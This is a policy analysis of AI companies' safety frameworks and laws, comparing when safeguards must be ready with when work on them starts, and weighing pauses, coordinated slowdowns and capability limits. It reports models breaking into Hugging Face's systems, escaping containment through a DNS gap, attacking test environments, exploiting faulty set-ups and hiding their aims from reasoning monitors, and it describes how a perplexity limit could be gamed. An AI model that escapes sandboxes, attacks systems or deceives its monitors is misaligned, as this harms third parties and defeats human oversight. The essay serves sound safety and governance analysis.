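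Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework uses "leading indicators", quick early assessments that identify which models need a deeper examination for dangerous abilities, including advanced autonomy. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can. The early assessments make the deeper examination happen sooner, but only indirectly speed up the work on safeguards.

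Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework includes a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Amazon will not deploy a model that exceeds one of its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Deployment is a rather late deadline for safeguards on automated research, because a company could use such a model internally to build better ones without releasing it.

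### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public, and to protect the models adequately. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

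The Code requires each signatory to define tiers of risk in its safety framework, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The estimate, which is one of the two inputs for calculating slack, can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions.

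The Code does not require companies to estimate how long the safeguards will take. Suppose a company expects to exceed its highest tier in six to 18 months, and the security project for the next tier will take 22 months. The project would be four to 16 months late, but the company could meet the forecasting requirement without estimating the project's length, and so without discovering the delay.

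Another provision comes closer to a duty to start preparing. Signatories may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. If a company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. The provision sets no fixed length for "soon", and it concerns the risks of a particular model. It could require a company to strengthen a classifier before the next round of training, but it would be much harder to use to make a company start constructing a building it will need in three years.

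OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. It describes three tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model, but gives no forecast dates for them. The document is a public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code, so the full version may contain forecasts that the public can't see.

A forecast would have been valuable here. OpenAI defines its top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. Ten weeks after publishing the tiers, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached that level.

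### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally. They must also review the framework at least once a year and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, where a model that automates research would do most of its work.

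The Act leaves the content of the framework largely to the company and does not specify a security level, forecast or lead time. But a company that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary rule for when to start preparing safeguards could therefore become a legal duty if the company includes it in that framework.

OpenAI's promise to start work when a model appears likely to cross a threshold is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its wider approach. OpenAI designates a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under the California law. That document's chapter on risk assessment and safeguards has a rule about readiness instead. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection.

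OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may still have some legal force, because California forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But that provision would be difficult to use against OpenAI for starting to prepare safeguards late, since the company never defined "likely".

OpenAI's legal framework covers smaller disasters than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The legal framework uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. However, the legal framework applies mainly to models the company has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers Critical models throughout their development.

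New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so adequate safeguards would have had to be ready before deployment. After negotiations with the governor, the state adopted an approach much closer to California's. New York's final law requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law specifies when developers must begin work on the next safeguard.

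Both states thus require a company to have a plan and follow it. The company can meet this requirement even if its plan starts too late, as long as it describes the plan accurately.

| Developer or law | When safeguards must be ready | When work must begin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security during development; most other safeguards before deployment | When a model appears likely to cross the threshold |
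| OpenAI, Critical | During development | The same rule; for AI self-improvement, early enough to have made "significant progress" by High |
| OpenAI, practice since August 2026 | Monitoring during training for models at Sol's level or above; a safety review before each new stage | No further rule |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse safeguards before release; for AI research, also before high-risk internal use; security considered during development | A response plan after a model sets off an alert |
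| Meta | Before release; development stops if a catastrophic risk cannot be reduced | No rule |
| xAI | At deployment, measured by test scores | No rule |
| Microsoft | Before deployment; development also pauses if a risk cannot be sufficiently reduced | No rule, but early tests lead to a deeper examination |
| Amazon | Before deployment | No rule |
| EU Code of Practice | Before proceeding with development, release or use, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | No date, but a forecast of the next tier and action if risks will foreseeably soon be unacceptable |
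| California, SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | Only if the developer's own framework provides it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As the developer's own framework provides | Only if the developer's own framework provides it |

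## What to do when the capability arrives first

A developer with a dangerous model and an unfinished safeguard can restrict how people use the model, keep it from the public, stop the riskiest work on it, or stop training. These measures are listed roughly from least to most burdensome, and a developer can take several at once. The less burdensome ones reduce risk while the safeguard is being finished, but they don't delay the next capability threshold.

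### From restrictions to a full pause

Interim restrictions are the least disruptive option because customers can still use most of the model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and to admit other defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it judged risky. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Restrictions like these limit misuse by customers, but they don't prevent theft of the model, and they don't cover a model in training unless the company applies them there too.

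Withholding a model from release costs revenue but protects against misuse by the public. Staff can still use the model, and spies can still try to steal it. An unreleased model can also cause damage itself, as when a model that OpenAI never planned to release broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

A developer can also pause only the jobs that lack protection, if it knows which ones they are. Nobody was monitoring the Hugging Face model, because OpenAI had underestimated it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A partial pause fails in the same way if staff underestimate a model and leave its job running.

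Pausing training is the most expensive response. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the general ability to do this "capability restraint". He counts it as one of three things that make advanced AI safer to develop, along with progress in safety and the ability to judge risk. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but gives his own views.) A pause stops the model from gaining ability and from doing damage during a training run, but it doesn't make the existing weights harder to steal, so the company also has to isolate or delete them.

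The developer has to pause for as long as the safeguard is late. In the example where the pace of progress doubles every year, a developer that starts work on each classifier only when it reaches the earlier threshold would have to pause for 1.9, 5.1 and 6.6 months, because each classifier takes 11 months. Those figures assume research stops along with training. If researchers keep finding better methods during the pause, the next model will be a bigger jump in capability and the pause will gain less time.

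### OpenAI's pauses, by date

OpenAI used all four responses in 2026. Its decision to slow work on Astra may have been the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| From July | After the Hugging Face incident, stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access; paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
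| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra; paused work on Astra that did not meet its new controls |
| August 18 | Reported the two-week pause; kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical; judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 20 | Stopped a training run after an agent reached an outside chatbot |
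| September 25 | Announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| October 1 | Ended the pause |

OpenAI acted on suspicion in August, 25 days before it confirmed the result. Its tests during those 25 days supported the decision. When given 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about. It also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's protections. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, Astra would have stayed under the old controls for those weeks.

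The two-week pause was mainly a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra when it announced the pause, but on September 1 it linked those two weeks to the incident. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to deploy, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it continued smaller runs while the largest was on hold. The pause therefore probably extended the window by less than two weeks.

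OpenAI's new monitoring slows its work slightly but permanently. It adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, so a company that had a fixed supply of chips and monitored all its inference would need 12 weeks for work that used to take 10. The monitors also partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning, a weakness that more computing power may not fix. Fortune (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which that reasoning did not always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their aims.

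The September pause followed a failure in the newly tightened systems. OpenAI had meant the agent to search a stored copy of the web, but a gap in its filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, let the agent reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. Human reviewers received the alarm three minutes after monitoring raised it, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain the delay.

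OpenAI dates this pause from September 20 to October 1, but at first it stopped only the affected run. If the wider pause began when OpenAI announced it, it lasted about six days. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. OpenAI decided not to resume the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also said it expected to "hit pause" again.

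### What OpenAI had ready

OpenAI had prepared well for misuse by customers. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it released its first model rated High in cyber capability. For GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks. It could build Astra's protections on these safeguards, which helps explain how it went from "cannot rule out" to a release decision in 25 days. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

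OpenAI's research systems were much less ready. It already monitored its staff's use of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every job in which a model used tools. Its tests after the July incident suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had working safeguards but had not extended them to research, much as Anthropic had failed to extend its biological-weapons classifiers to contractors.

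OpenAI built most of the protection for research afterwards. Between July and September it isolated jobs that run untrusted code, and changed its networks so that breaking into one service would not by itself open a path to the internet. It moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first because that work was most likely to shorten the delay. After the September incident it blocked the DNS gap at two independent layers and published its first guidelines for safety cases in training. On November 9 it announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its safety news page, though a reliable way to stop runs would have been useful before either pause.

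Training also changed how Astra behaved. OpenAI built tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the tests resembled an incident OpenAI had already studied, so they provide little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

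OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. OpenAI could resume work this soon because it was mostly applying known security methods and extending existing safeguards. Such short pauses would hardly help a company that had yet to start on a classifier that takes seven months to develop, let alone a secure building.

### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic paused less of its work that summer, though some of it for longer. After its models entered real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31.

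Anthropic had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. During the pause it moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and used monitors to search records of recent evaluations. The search found several faulty set-ups that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic also asked outside evaluators to check before every test that the environment has no internet access, and to have the model look for ways out first, under close supervision.

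Anthropic looked for these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own, so without that disclosure the faulty environments might have stayed in use.

In mid-August Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement but notes that neither company was stopping altogether. Anthropic's position would still allow it to pause particular environments. But the position depends on Anthropic knowing whether its safeguards hold, and the gap on its contractors' platforms shows that it has not always known.

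### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. Its reason is the usual objection to a long pause, that if a careful developer stops, less careful ones take the lead. They gain customers, staff and influence over the rules, and one of them is the first to build the most dangerous systems. This leaves the world less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

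The argument against pausing holds only if rivals would keep going, are close enough to overtake, and are less careful. Losing the lead must also do more harm than the pause would prevent.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the rival's model may be just as dangerous whether or not the careful developer pauses. Suppose two companies are equally advanced, and each has a 2% chance a month of causing a serious accident while its safeguards are unfinished. If both continue for three months, the chance of at least one accident is 11.4%. If one pauses, it falls to 5.9%. Falling behind would have to raise later risks by more than 5.5 percentage points to cancel the benefit of pausing.

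A careful company's pause might increase the risk if the main danger is a catastrophe that any one developer can cause, and if the company would have used its lead to prevent it. A pause does much more good against accidents in a developer's own systems. For example, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the model, and pausing that test would have prevented the attack regardless of what Google or Anthropic was doing.

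Whether rivals can overtake depends on the length of the pause. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman write that September's pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they don't quantify it. A pause of 11 days loses a company its lead only if a rival is less than 11 days behind. The objection is strong when a company must wait for a secure facility that is 20 months late, since few companies could stay ahead through a pause that long.

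The same distinction applies between countries. In September President Trump refused to slow American AI, saying that the United States was "leading China by a lot". If the lead is that large, a pause of a few weeks would not end it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a similar argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

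Mowshowitz also questions the premise that a careful company does more good when it leads the field. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top". It shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition for staff and customers to spread them. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's progress also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, and that a company can set an example from second place.

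The pauses in the summer of 2026 are weak evidence about whether AI companies would follow a rival's pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work, but each was responding to its own incidents. Neither pause showed what would happen if one company stopped for six months and the other had no reason of its own to stop.

### Agreeing to slow down together

A coordinated slowdown would avoid most of this problem, because no company would fall behind its competitors by slowing down. Anthropic distinguishes such a slowdown from a single company's decisions to put safety before speed, and said in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for a coordinated slowdown as soon as possible.

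In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a three-part plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for bank supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states to the extent that they can verify them. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately.

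Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI. The second is his fear that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. The example classifier takes more than six months, even with AI's help.

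He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Today's models do show deception, cheating and unauthorized attacks, so researchers could use the time. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. One extra year would lengthen the shortest window in the worked example to 16.4 months, enough for the 11-month classifier. Two would lengthen it to 28.4 months, too short for a 36-month facility that nobody had started.

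Limits on progress would lengthen the window, but a company is unlikely to accept them if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to them. Outside evaluators could help check this, though they would not lengthen the window by themselves. OpenAI has since invited four organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside. Amodei says some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

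International agreement looks further off. In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to advocate common ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, which could help companies choose safeguards but would not slow development.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In November OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Stanciuc (2026) reports the first version, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

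If companies kept to such a rule, the next level could not arrive until its safeguards were ready. The window would lengthen to fit the lead time, rather than by a fixed number of months, so the slack could not be negative. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

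They suggest using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model predicts each word of a test text (strictly, each token) from the words before it, and p is the probability it gave the correct word. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in 20, its perplexity is 20.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They find three main weaknesses:

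- **Companies could cheat.** A model that never uses the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler trick might pass. If a model gave the correct word a ten-thousandth of its true probability in one case out of 100, its perplexity would rise by about 10%.
- **Unused progress would build up.** Researchers would keep finding better methods during the limit, and a company could use them all once it ended. Suppose scores would otherwise rise by one point a month, half of it from better methods. After a six-month limit, the company has three points of progress in store, so the window has grown by three months instead of six.
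- **Training after the text-prediction stage would continue.** Larsen and colleagues think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. In that case the limit would barely delay OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which a superhuman research agent would meet.

They support the proposal anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that delay is useful even if companies later make up some of the lost progress, that limits on research methods could reduce how much they make up, and that companies could amend a flawed standard. They would prefer a version that includes such limits from the start.

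A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has found that faulty tasks can teach models to cheat. Pachocki proposed using perplexity together with "other measurements". If those included tests of cyberattack and research ability, the limits would match the dangers in the safety frameworks much more closely.

### A speed limit in law

In his second essay, Amodei proposes that legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building its successors. Such a limit would directly address the faster progress that shortens the window for preparing safeguards. In the worked example, holding progress at today's rate would keep all three windows at 12 months, instead of letting them fall to 9.1, 5.9 and 4.4 months, so the classifier, which takes 11 months to prepare, would be ready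 a month early each time.

Enforcing a limit of twice the earlier rate would require a much better measure of the pace. METR estimated Anthropic's pace at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. With that much uncertainty, a regulator could not tell whether a company was obeying the limit.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, who could help measure that growth. But the power to set limits could take effect too late. If Congress passed the law in month 0 of the worked example and the power took effect 18 months later, models would already have passed two of the three thresholds and would be about six weeks from the third.
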